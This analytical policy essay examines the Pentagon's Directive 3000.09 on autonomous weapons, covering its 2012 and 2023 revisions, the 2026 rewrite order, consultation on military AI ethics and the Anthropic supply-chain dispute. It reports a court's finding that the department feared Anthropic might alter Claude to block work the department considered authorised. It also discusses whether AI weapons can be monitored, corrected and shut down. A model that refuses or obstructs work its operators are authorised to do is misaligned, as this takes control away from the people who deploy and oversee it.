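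Former officials told Defense One that halving the staff of the Pentagon's testing-oversight office might make its second opinions worse but might not reduce safety (*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office*, 2025). The cuts did not stop testing, because the services run the tests themselves.

A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes but left staff with too much work and without the expertise to oversee some programmes. GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", including in whether they work and survive in combat (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*).

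GAO looked at weapons in general, but under Directive 3000.09 the office also oversees standards for operational testing and decides when a new operating state needs more trials. An overloaded office could neglect either job without anyone breaking a rule. For example, if its staff don't have time to study an update to the munition, they won't order new test flights.

The office has also dropped programmes from its oversight list, including the Army's Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, according to a U.S. Senate letter. Directive 3000.09 requires rigorous testing whether or not a weapon is on that list. But if a weapon is not on the list and does not go to senior review, the service that wants it also judges the test results. When a weapon does go to senior review, the three officials still depend heavily on evidence from the service.

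The Pentagon ended its public weapons testing reports in August 2026, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). Outsiders now have less information about weapons testing as well.

### Too little review or too much

Human Rights Watch wants the Department of Defense to limit waivers and make its reviews transparent. It also objects that the policy binds only the department, leaving out law enforcement, border control, and the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones. The department cannot extend the policy to those agencies by rewriting its own directive.

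The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* describes the department as a "transparent global leader." That is a fair description of its rules, which it publishes in detail, but its silence about how it applies them is harder to defend. An enemy could learn something from the name of a weapon under review, but not much from the yearly number of approvals, refusals and waivers. The department disclosed one such number, zero, in 2019.

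Horowitz (2025), whose former office wrote the 2023 text, gives the fullest defence of the reviews in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. He calls them a "simple checklist" based on rules that already apply to all weapons, and argues that existing processes scrutinise the exempt defensive weapons enough. Troops may also trust a weapon more if they know senior officials have examined it. CSIS, by contrast, called the process "incredibly rigorous". Both descriptions could be accurate, because it may take hundreds of test flights to answer a simple question such as whether a weapon works against a clever enemy.

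Horowitz thinks the complaint that policy slows autonomous weapons is partly right but blames myths about the directive. Officials who wrongly believe that it bans these weapons, requires a human in the loop or restricts prototypes may give up before they apply. Clearer communication would help. Outsiders cannot judge whether the reviews themselves cause long delays, because the directive sets no deadline for them and the department does not publish how long they take.

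Hegseth has pressed for speed most openly on defences against drones. In a memo of 5 November 2026, he told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use these defences as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). He wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection. A spokesperson had earlier said the task force would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*).

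The threat is real, but senior review is probably not the main obstacle, because many of the jammers and supervised guns that protect bases from drones are exempt from it. The memo keeps legal reviews and sends completed ones to the General Counsel through the task force's legal adviser. Recording delays is reasonable, but the department would learn more if it also recorded the faults that reviewers caught during those delays.

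Senator Ruben Gallego fears that the update to Directive 3000.09 ordered in June 2026 will relax testing too much. In a letter to Hegseth that month, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would prevent friendly fire and harm to civilians if it shortened testing. He also warned that an adversary could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, to make the ally restrict American bases or overflights. Trials against an opponent who adapts are the best chance of finding such a weakness beforehand. But they are slow and expensive, so anyone trying to field weapons faster will be tempted to cut them.

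## How the directive was written in 2012 and revised since

Directive 3000.09 requires trials against an adaptive enemy, and officials can change that requirement by rewriting the directive. They have produced two full versions, in 2012 and 2023. President Trump's order of June 2026 began another rewrite, but officials had published no text by 6 December.

### How a draft becomes a directive

A directive starts in the office responsible for its subject, in this case the office of the Under Secretary for Policy. That office sends a draft to the services, the Joint Staff, the testers and others in the department. Each can concur, concur with comments or "nonconcur", the department's word for a formal objection. The drafters revise the text and try to settle the objections. Lawyers then check it, and the Secretary or Deputy Secretary signs it.

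Compromise can produce vague wording. The current directive requires a new senior review if a weapon's targets or algorithms change "substantially". Testers might want a review for every new type of target, while a service that updates its munitions weekly would want hardly any, and both could accept "substantially". Outsiders can't tell whether the word was a compromise, because the department does not normally publish comments on drafts.

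### The 2012 text

Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the first directive. He later joined the think tank CNAS, where he annotated the second version in *NOTEWORTHY* (Scharre 2023) and called it the first major update since the original.

The group treated autonomous weapons mainly as a safety problem. The stated aim of the 2012 Department of Defense directive was to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements. A week after it came out, the Federation of American Scientists published a notice quoting some of the causes the drafters had in mind: human error, poor interaction between people and machines, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors and enemy cyber attacks. The Patriot accidents of 2003 fit that list well. Better testing cannot settle the separate question of whether a machine should ever choose to kill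 a person.

The finished text shows which options the drafters did not choose, but not how hard they argued about them. A ban on weapons that select their own targets would have covered the Phalanx gun, which had protected Navy ships since 1980, unless the drafters made exceptions. Requiring a person to approve every shot would have created the same problem. The drafters could also have left autonomous weapons to the ordinary rules for buying equipment, but that would have given the service that wanted a weapon most of the say over it.

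The 2012 directive allowed familiar kinds of weapons to go ahead and required senior officials to review unfamiliar ones. This meant that the drafters did not have to predict which future weapons would be acceptable, but also that the policy's strictness would depend on who held those senior posts.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) attached its new reviews to existing procedures. Its references include the department's rules on information security, acquisition and non-lethal weapons. Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter signed the directive on 21 November 2012, and it would expire on 21 November 2022 unless the department renewed it. An amendment in May 2017 appears to have removed the expiry date, which had been the only fixed reason to revisit the text.

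The department explained the directive poorly, or at least not often enough. Almost ten years after Carter signed it, CSIS was still correcting the belief that it banned autonomous weapons or required a human in the loop.

### The 2023 rewrite

Officials cited advances in technology and changes in the department's structure and in the security environment as reasons for revising the directive, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). The change in structure was probably the hardest to ignore. The 2012 directive required approval from the Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, but the department split that post in two in 2018, so for almost five years the directive named a reviewer whose position no longer existed.

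Michael Horowitz's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, part of the Under Secretary for Policy's organisation, handled the rewrite. In 2022, while the update was still being planned, Horowitz told an interviewer that "the fundamental approach in the directive remains sound". A radical rethink was therefore unlikely, whatever other offices said in their comments. CSIS reported that the department had meant to finish by the end of 2022, but Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks's new version took effect on 25 January 2023.

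| Provision | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 15 pages | 24 pages |
| Standard for human involvement | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | The same |
| Senior reviewers | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics; Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under Secretary for Policy; Research and Engineering before development, Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
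| Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles | No exemption from review | Exempt if they attack only materiel |
| AI ethical principles | Not yet written | Apply to weapons that use AI |
| Help for developers | Written guidelines for review | Guidelines, a flow chart and a working group |

The 2012 directive defined an autonomous weapon as one that acts without further intervention by "a human operator". The 2023 revision also changed this phrase to "an operator". An operator under the directive is still a person, so the change is less alarming than it looks.

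Horowitz told reporters that the update was "not a major policy change" and that he wanted people inside and outside the Pentagon to understand the directive the same way, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Lawfare also found little difference in substance but welcomed a clearer account of which weapons need more scrutiny. Human Rights Watch agreed that the department had not radically changed its policy and considered the new text inadequate for that reason.

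The Arms Control Association read the update differently, as an attempt to make autonomous weapons easier to deploy by clarifying how to get them approved. Both readings can be right, because a developer who knows which steps to take is more likely to apply, even if every step is as demanding as before. But the new exemption for weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles did more than clarify the process. It removed the senior review for a whole group of weapons, so calling the update "not a major policy change" somewhat understates its effect.

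The department explained this version much better than the first. Horowitz briefed reporters before its release, and the department published an announcement and a news story. Developers could take their questions to the working group, which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) described as a way to facilitate the senior reviews.

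The next reissue may omit much of this help, because the flow chart and the working group's instructions are obvious candidates for removal to meet the department's 12-page limit.

### What the June 2026 memorandum orders

The third round began when the President signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. NSPM-11 argues that previous administrations slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy", allowed dangerous dependence on single vendors and made it hard for troops to get the most advanced technology. It also argues that competitors meanwhile kept developing autonomous technologies and using them "with little regard for appropriate human oversight".

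The memorandum gives no example of a weapon that Directive 3000.09 delayed or blocked. Such weapons may exist, but the department keeps its reviews secret. Horowitz blames much of the delay on officials who misunderstand the directive. If he is right, loosening the directive would help less than explaining it better.

Section 3(a) requires an update within 90 days and yearly reviews meant to keep up with the "rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems". The updated directive should make the department adopt AI deliberately and leave commanders' authority intact. It must also be consistent with the four policy pillars in section 2.

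Critics most often quote the first pillar's aim of "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which concerns AI for national security in general and does not mention weapons reviews. The aim still matters for the directive because of the consistency requirement. An official who considered the senior reviews unnecessary could cite it, while one who wanted to keep them could cite the pillar on assurance, which calls for rigorous testing and for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

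The word "controllable", read strictly, could even tighten the directive. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". The 2023 text allows the loitering munition from the earlier examples to operate without a link to its operator while it searches for a launcher. Nobody can monitor that munition during the attack or correct it if it dives at a logging truck. The drafters could avoid the problem by counting a software fix after the mission as corrective action, but that fix would come too late to protect the truck's driver.

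The deadlines are also in an odd order. The Secretary had 90 days to update the directive, but the memorandum allows 120 days for standard methods of testing national security AI, so a directive issued on time would have come out about a month before the test methods it ought to refer to. The memorandum also rescinded the previous President's memorandum and its associated guidance immediately, but gave the government 90 days to write a new policy on governing AI in national security systems.

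EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. The title fairly describes what happened to the rescinded guidance, but it does not apply to Directive 3000.09, which stayed in force unchanged until the Secretary signed another document.

CSIS notes that the memorandum puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Under the department's normal timetable, a full reissue takes 160 of the year's roughly 250 working days, so reissuing the directive annually would occupy the Policy office for well over half of every year. Developers of weapons that take several years to build would also have to work under rules that might change each January. A review that usually ended in no change or a short amendment would be much more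 practical.

### Senator Gallego's questions

A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Gallego (2026) sent Hegseth six questions and asked for answers by 26 June. Gallego doubted that anyone had properly analysed how changes made in 90 days might increase the risks to American troops.

Gallego asked whether the department had assessed the possibility that adversaries would use incidents with autonomous weapons to deprive the United States of its bases and overflight rights, and he asked to see any such assessment. He asked whether, and how often, allies had received briefings about autonomous weapons fielded in their territory or passing through it. He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm while it develops, tests and fields weapons.

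Two of the six questions also cover AI decision aids. Gallego asked how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire caused by a tool's targeting recommendations. The 2023 directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it might not prevent such incidents unless the department widened its scope.

The letter would have been more useful if Gallego had also asked about the drafting, including which clauses the department meant to change, which offices would comment and whether Congress could see a draft. He copied the letter to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and to the general in charge of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, but not to the Under Secretary for Policy, whose office wrote the 2023 version of the directive.

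Hegseth's office had not replied when Gallego spoke to NOTUS the following week, though it still had some days left to do so. It is unclear whether it replied later. A defence official gave NOTUS a statement that cited Directive 3000.09 to support the claim that an operator "has always been in the loop" when the department uses autonomous capabilities.

The directive contains no such rule. The official may have meant that a person always decides to launch the weapon, but readers would naturally take this to mean that a person approves each attack. Horowitz had tried to clear up this confusion in 2023, but three years later the department was spreading it to the press.

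Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the update, because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons and had designed the 2023 text to adapt to new technology. He saw more need for Congress to write human decision-making on the use of force into law.

### After the deadline

The 90 days ran out on 3 September. By 6 December there was still no public sign of a new directive, so there is no new text to compare with the 2023 version. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026), an essay published on 23 September, still described the two senior reviews as current requirements and cited revising them as one of the fashionable remedies for slow procurement.

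Secrecy could explain the silence. The department could have signed a new text and withheld it, or changed the policy through a memorandum on its restricted website. In either case, the defence committees should have heard about it, because the law requires the department to notify them within 30 days of any change to the directive. There is little evidence for either possibility, and a delay seems more likely.

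The department is not especially late by its own standards. About 124 working days passed between 5 June and 6 December. If the Policy office had had a draft ready on the day Trump signed the order and then followed the normal timetable for a reissue, it would finish in late January 2027, almost exactly four years after the last version. Amending a few clauses takes 98 working days, so an amendment could have been ready in late October.

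Officials may also have had a good reason to wait, because the annual defence bill could write parts of the review process into law, and a directive issued before it passed might need correcting within weeks. The department was also busy with other plans for autonomy, some of which it could advance with much less paperwork. The guidance for Autonomous Warfare Command that Vincent obtained in December, for example, is one page long.

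The 2023 directive still applies, because a missed deadline does not suspend it. A developer who wants to field the loitering munition needs the same signatures as before.

### Whether a slower process makes better policy

The three rounds differ on more than speed, which makes it hard to separate the effect of time from everything else.

| | 2012 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Length of drafting unclear | More than half a year from public plan to signature | 90 days ordered; 184 gone by 6 December |
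| Consultation inside the department | A working group | Led by the Policy office | Unknown; the order names no office to consult |
| Public explanation | Little that lasted | Press briefing, announcement and news story | Reasons for the order, but no text to explain |

The missing names in the 2026 column are slightly surprising, because NSPM-11 lists several officials who must work together or consult one another on most of its other tasks. For the directive, it names only the Secretary, which leaves consultation to the department's own rules.

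The best argument for revising the directive slowly is that rules often have reasons their critics have forgotten. Wood and Hamilton point out that many rules that seem unnecessary were written after mishaps, some of them deadly. An official who hurriedly deletes a paragraph about operator displays may not know which accident prompted it, but a tester given three weeks to comment might.

However, more time would have helped only if someone had used it to work through particular cases. The 2023 revision had no 90-day deadline, and it still left oddities such as the exemption that covers a gun on an uncrewed boat but not one at an unstaffed radar station. The text also sets no time limit on an operator's selection of a group of targets, a gap that Just Security was still asking the department to address in July 2026.

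Delay also causes problems. The directive listed a reviewer whose position no longer existed for years because nobody reopened the text. The 2023 version came out only eight weeks after ChatGPT, so its drafters probably had little chance to think about language models in weapons. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on this technology may be out of date six months after it is written. That is a reason to review the directive often, though not necessarily to rush the reviews.

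While the reviews stay secret, it is almost impossible for outsiders to establish whether any version of the directive made weapons safer. The claim that slower drafting gives better policy is plausible but untested, because there are two finished texts but no results to compare.

Redrafting the directive may also be the wrong way to gain speed. Wood and Hamilton argue that cutting paperwork cannot remove the main difficulty with weapons that use machine learning. Units have good reason to retrain such a weapon on fresh battlefield data, but even a small change in the data can alter its behaviour in ways that are hard to follow, and testing one version can take longer than building the next.

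They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence firms to comment on designs while engineers are still working on them. If an adviser noticed in the first month that the loitering munition could not break off an attack, the firm could fix this before building five later versions on the same design. The formal reviews should then go faster because the reviewers would find fewer surprises.

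The proposal has two weak points. Firms would decide whether to ask for advice, so those that need it most might not ask. An adviser who has spent a year helping shape a weapon may also be slow to admit it has a serious fault, so somebody else should still sign the approval. But the department could try the idea with a few firms under the existing directive, without waiting for the new one.

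## How outside experts and the public are consulted

Wood and Hamilton want advisers inside defence firms who would comment while engineers can still change a design. The Department of Defense has sometimes let outsiders comment on its policies while those policies could still change, most fully in 2018 and 2019, when an advisory board held hearings on the ethics of military AI. But "outreach" can also mean explaining a finished text or lobbying foreign diplomats, and each activity needs different evidence to show that it worked.

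| Activity | Example | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for advice before a text is fixed | Public hearings on AI ethics in 2019 | A clause that someone can trace to a comment |
| Testing a draft on critics | Senior officers' questions about the draft principles | Differences between the draft and the next version, with reasons |
| Explaining a finished policy | A call with campaigners after the 2023 directive came out | Fewer people misdescribe the policy |
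| Persuading other states | US papers at the UN talks on autonomous weapons | Other governments change their votes, rules or weapons |

Counts of attendees and comments show that people took part, but not whether their input had any effect. For example, DARPA's required reports on the In the Moment outreach events did not have to identify any resulting changes.

### The hearings of 2018 and 2019

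In July 2018, Department of Defense leaders asked the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside advisers, to propose ethical principles for AI, according to the department. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the board. That October, Inside Defense reported that employees at several technology companies opposed working on military AI. The board had just approved a plan for nine months of public meetings and expert roundtables. It finished its work about three months late.

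According to the supporting document to the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, the board planned to pair each closed session for experts with a hearing where anyone could speak. Only the experts met at Harvard in January 2019, because a government shutdown had closed the office that publishes the Federal Register, where the board had to announce public meetings. The board held both kinds of session at Carnegie Mellon in March and at Stanford in April. So many experts wanted to attend the Stanford session that the board split them into two groups. People who could not travel could comment through the board's website.

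The document lists 38 participants in the expert sessions. They included a retired four-star general, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, a policy adviser from the ICRC and the Silicon Valley lead of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The board's staff also interviewed others, including Michael Horowitz, whose office later rewrote Directive 3000.09.

An internal working group of about 25 organisations met monthly, joined by officials from partner countries. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians then "cross-examined" the draft principles. The board says they pointed out operational problems that the principles might have made worse. The board also held a classified session to look for weaknesses in the principles and an exercise to test them in realistic scenarios.

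The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* reports that the board heard from more than 100 experts and received almost 200 pages of public comments. It is much harder to establish what any of this input changed. The board explains that it chose the word "equitable" over "fair", the more usual term in AI ethics, because the department doesn't want its fights to be fair. That sounds like an officer's objection, but the board doesn't attribute it to anyone. The board also doesn't appear to have published the draft that the officers questioned, so outsiders can't compare it with the final version.

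### What changed between proposal and adoption

CSET noted that critics were still raising concerns about military AI when the board unveiled its proposal at Georgetown University on 31 October 2019. The department announced the final principles on 24 February 2020. By then it was preparing to speed up its use of AI on the battlefield, according to the Associated Press's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020).

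GovCIO Media's *Defense Department Officially Adopts AI Ethics Principles* called the final list "just about identical" to the board's. The five headings are the same, but the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* has different text under each one.

| Principle | The board's proposal | The adopted version |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People use appropriate judgment and answer for how AI is developed, deployed and used, and for its outcomes | Personnel use appropriate judgment "and care"; the text no longer mentions outcomes |
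| Equitable | Avoid unintended bias that would inadvertently harm people | "Minimize" unintended bias; the text no longer mentions harm |
| Traceable | Technical experts understand the system and can audit its methods and data | "Relevant personnel" understand it, with the same auditable methods and data |
| Reliable | Define where the system may be used; test its safety, security and robustness throughout its life | The same, but with "effectiveness" instead of robustness |
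| Governable | The system can detect and avoid unintended harm; people or automatic controls can shut it down if it escalates a conflict or otherwise misbehaves | It can detect and avoid unintended consequences; the department can shut it down if it behaves in unintended ways |

Some of the changes made the principles stricter. The department replaced the board's "should" with "will". The term "relevant personnel" could include the analyst who uses a launcher-finding tool as well as the engineers who built it.

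Other changes loosened the board's wording. Suppose an AI tool nominates a logging truck as a target, everyone follows the procedures and the strike kills the driver. Someone would still be responsible for the outcome under the board's wording, but under the adopted wording each person could say that they had developed, deployed or used the tool with appropriate care.

Replacing "robustness" also matters. The White House memorandum of June 2026 defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including conditions the designers did not intend. A tool could therefore be effective in its planned uses without being robust.

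One of the board's more original concerns was that AI systems on opposing sides might react to each other faster than leaders could look for a diplomatic way out, which is why it used the word "escalatory". It modelled its remedy on stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices hit a set threshold. For the military, it suggested limiting how much force a system may use, separating AI systems used in cyber operations, and adding layers of authorisation. "Unintended behavior" in the final text presumably covers escalation, but without the word "escalatory", a reader would not know to look for it.

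The department's announcement did not explain any of these edits. They could have come from critics, lawyers or a careful copy editor.

### The principles since January 2026

The board's first recommendation was that the department formalise the principles so that they would last. The department used a memorandum, which a later Secretary can override with another.

Hegseth has partly done so. In its AI strategy of 9 January, the Department of War (2026) ordered the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy. The order appears under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". The strategy does not name or expressly revoke the 2020 principles. In a speech that month, published by the Department of War, Hegseth said, "Gone are the days of equitable AI". He said responsible AI would now mean "objectively truthful" AI that the department uses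 securely and within the law.

Defense One (2026) interpreted the strategy as including responsible AI and ethical considerations among the "blockers" to eliminate. That goes a little further than the text, which lists data sharing, testing, contracting and hiring as areas with blockers and discusses responsible AI separately. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which an official could apply to ethics reviews.

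All five principles therefore formally remain in place, though the Secretary has publicly rejected one of them. They also keep some force through Directive 3000.09, which the Congressional Research Service noted in March 2026 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with them.

Hegseth links "equitable" with diversity programmes, but the board was also worried about errors. One example it gave was a formula Idaho used to allocate disability benefits, which had flawed data and gave disproportionate results for some groups. Similarly, a tool trained on one region's trucks could wrongly flag farmers' trucks in another. Hegseth's standard of factual accuracy would also rule out that error, so dropping "equitable" may make little difference to targeting. It could matter more in promotion decisions, since the board expected the principle to apply mainly outside combat.

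### Persuading other governments

The United States has taken part in UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons since 2014. In 2017 and 2018, lawyers from the Defense and State Departments wrote four papers for the talks. One was the paper on human judgment discussed earlier, and the others covered the characteristics of these weapons, the law of war and possible humanitarian benefits. In the paper on humanitarian benefits, they argued that automated functions for finding and engaging targets could make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians.

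There is little sign that the papers changed other governments' minds. In 2021 the United States proposed a voluntary code of conduct, which won little support, according to Human Rights Watch. By early 2023 more than 70 countries considered a new treaty necessary and urgent. The talks have not produced one, but this doesn't show that the United States persuaded other governments, because the talks work by consensus and a single government can block a treaty.

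The United States had more success outside the UN. In November 2023 the State Department published voluntary commitments called the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The declaration applies to weapons, decision-support systems, and software for payroll and recruitment, according to an official account on the website of the 315th Airlift Wing. It therefore covers tools like Maven, which Directive 3000.09 does not.

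By 27 November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration. Many governments therefore found the text acceptable, which is useful in a field with few agreed rules. Better evidence of the declaration's effect would be an endorser that had set up legal reviews of its AI weapons, or changed how it trains operators, because of it. The Congressional Research Service was still citing the November 2024 count sixteen months later, so the campaign for signatures had probably stalled.

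The US position hardened under Trump. In November 2025, the United States voted in a UN General Assembly committee against a resolution on autonomous weapons that most countries supported. In February 2026, at a summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, about a third of the countries present endorsed a set of principles, but the United States and China did not.

The White House memorandum of June 2026 asks the Secretary of State for a strategy to engage allies on AI, but the strategy's purpose is to share findings about foreign threats. Diplomats could still promote the 2023 declaration alongside that work, but they would have to explain why other countries should accept American principles when Washington had just declined to endorse a similar list.

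### One advisory board instead of two

The Defense Innovation Board no longer exists as a separate body. On 29 January 2026, Hegseth approved its merger with the Defense Science Board, according to the Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026). The Science Board was about 70 years old and the Innovation Board about ten. Defense One's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026) warned that the administration's cuts to research funding could hinder the work the new board is supposed to streamline.

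After a second round of appointments, the new board had 33 members. The Department of War said the board would provide "one voice for innovation" in place of competing recommendations. That will save officials time, but when two groups of experts disagree, officials at least learn that the question is harder than it looks.

The Science, Technology and Innovation Board says it advises the Secretary and other senior leaders and was established by the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The Under Secretary also helps approve autonomous weapons for development and oversees the department's AI office. Members who doubted a weapon or an AI tool might therefore be criticising the work of the official who set up their board.

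The new board met in closed session for three days in Huntsville, Alabama, in May 2026, according to the Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting*. The Defense Innovation Board (2024) received 77 public comments before an open session in January 2024. One closed meeting doesn't prove a general policy of secrecy, and the old board also held a classified session on the AI principles. But the new board has not yet held any public event comparable to the 2019 hearings.

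Congress may soon make the board harder to abolish. Section 213 of the negotiated defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would write the board into law. The old Innovation Board was discretionary, so the department could merge it into another body. A statutory board would be better protected, but it could still go years without working on AI ethics if no Secretary asked it to. Section 223 of the bill would change the role of JASON, a group of independent scientists that has advised the government on defence since the Cold War.

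### Is consultation worth the time?

Outsiders can notice problems that no office inside the department has a reason to raise. The innovation board, for instance, noted that the government protects some contractors from paying for harm their products cause to third parties, and warned that this could encourage companies to take more risks when developing AI. An office that wants a contractor to deliver quickly is unlikely to raise this concern.

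Consultation may also earn trust, though nobody seems to have measured whether the 2019 hearings did. Google now supplies its Gemini models to the department, but money and a changed political climate could explain that just as well. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark took part in the expert sessions while working at OpenAI. They later co-founded Anthropic, which has since fallen out with the department over limits on its model, so a day of discussion in 2019 evidently didn't settle what either side would accept in a contract.

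Critics often complain that officials choose whom to hear. This applies less to the innovation board, which deliberately sought people with different levels of support for the department and invited a campaigner who wanted many autonomous weapons banned. But most of the named participants worked for American universities, companies or research institutes, and few if any spoke for civilians in places where American forces had fought. People who have lived near a drone's search area might have raised concerns beyond the average error rate.

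The department can also consult outside groups too late. Human Rights Watch took part in a briefing for civil society groups on 30 January 2023, five days after the new Directive 3000.09 came out. Campaigners had found a worrying change in its definition of an unintended engagement. The old definition covered force "resulting in damage" to people or objects that operators had not meant to target, while the new one covers only force "against" them. If a munition hits the right launcher and the blast wrecks a clinic next door, that might have counted as an unintended engagement under the old wording but not under the new.

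An official replied that the department had meant to broaden the definition. If so, the campaigners had found a drafting mistake that somebody could have fixed a week earlier. The wording did not change, but the briefing was still useful because it put the official's interpretation on record.

The 2026 update could repeat the problem. The President's order includes no public consultation. Just Security's advice on the definitions came out seven weeks into the 90 days and reached the department only as a published article. Since the update is already months late, the department could publish a draft, take comments for 30 days, and then list the main suggestions it rejected and why. The directive is unclassified, so a draft would reveal little that an enemy could not read later.

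The most cynical objection is that consultation serves to legitimize decisions already made. Critics who hold this view can cite the innovation board, which wrote that its principles were not designed to restrict the department's capabilities and called the department "a deeply ethical organization". The board also published the names of well-known participants, although it made clear that they did not necessarily endorse the result.

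Still, publishing the principles gave outsiders a standard to hold the department to. GAO auditors could later count the unfinished tasks in the plan for carrying them out. Because the board also published its proposal, anyone can see that the department removed "outcomes" from the list of things its personnel are responsible for. Outsiders would not know about this change if the board had given its advice behind closed doors, as its successor did in Huntsville.

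## Limits set by suppliers' contracts and by Congress

An advisory board can only recommend limits on military AI, but a company that supplies a model can set them in its contract, and Congress can set them by law. In 2026, one company's attempt to hold to its limits led to litigation in two courts. Congress has so far mostly asked the Department of Defense to report what it does.

### Usage terms and "any lawful use"

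Companies that sell access to AI models usually attach a usage policy that lists what customers may not do. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic's policy forbids customers to use its models to incite violence or to develop or design weapons. AI companies have more need of such policies than missile makers do, because the same language model can summarise a repair manual, rank possible targets or, in principle, pick a target for a loitering munition, and the company may not know which use a customer intends.

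In his January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" wording into the department's AI contracts within 180 days. Under that wording the department may use a model for anything the law permits, and the supplier can't add prohibitions of its own.

The clause leaves the department's own lawyers to judge, at least at first, what is allowed, although it doesn't legalise anything. Those lawyers have few statutes to apply. The Congressional Research Service wrote that, as of April 2026, Congress had not legislated on the department's use of AI models or on the models' reliability. If a commander wanted a language model to choose the loitering munition's targets, the main obstacles would be the tests and senior approval required by Directive 3000.09, which the department can rewrite.

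### The dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. According to later press reports, American forces used Anthropic's model, Claude, in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic reportedly asked how the department was using Claude, and officials began to worry that the company might object to some operations and try to limit them. The department asked Anthropic and other AI companies to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes".

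Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its policy but refused two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using its technology. Hegseth then directed the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could endanger national security. He also told the department to bar contractors, suppliers and partners from working with Anthropic, and allowed up to six months to move to other products.

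The United States began striking Iran at about the same time, reportedly using Claude through the Maven Smart System to help generate targets. The six-month transition allowed for this, but it was odd for the department to rely in combat on a product whose maker it had just called a security risk. This suggests that the department could not quickly replace Claude.

Anthropic went to two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two legal designations (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). A district judge in California granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused Anthropic's request for a stay. The Congressional Research Service wrote that this refusal undid the injunction, but the later rulings make more sense if the two cases ran in parallel.

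In August the California judge ruled against the department. She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September the appeals court voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which Anthropic had argued was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the department's powers. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work the department considered authorised, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

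The two rulings rest on different laws, so one does not cancel the other. But Anthropic needed to win both cases to stop the Pentagon from removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work. The September decision therefore let the Pentagon continue doing both, and Anthropic said it was considering further review. Huamani wrote that the ruling let the Pentagon "continue" the removal, so the removal was apparently unfinished a month after the original six-month period ended. The March injunction may have slowed it.

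### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Trump's order. The wording it published let the department use its models for all lawful purposes and barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

OpenAI's wording sounds close to what Anthropic wanted, but the last condition makes it much weaker. Directive 3000.09 has no general rule requiring human control, so a weapon that had passed senior review could probably meet OpenAI's wording, even though Anthropic's refusal would have covered it.

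OpenAI also said it would run its models only in the cloud, which may matter more because a munition that has to work while the enemy jams its communications can't rely on a model in a distant data centre. The restriction would not stop anyone from using the model at headquarters to choose the munition's targets beforehand.

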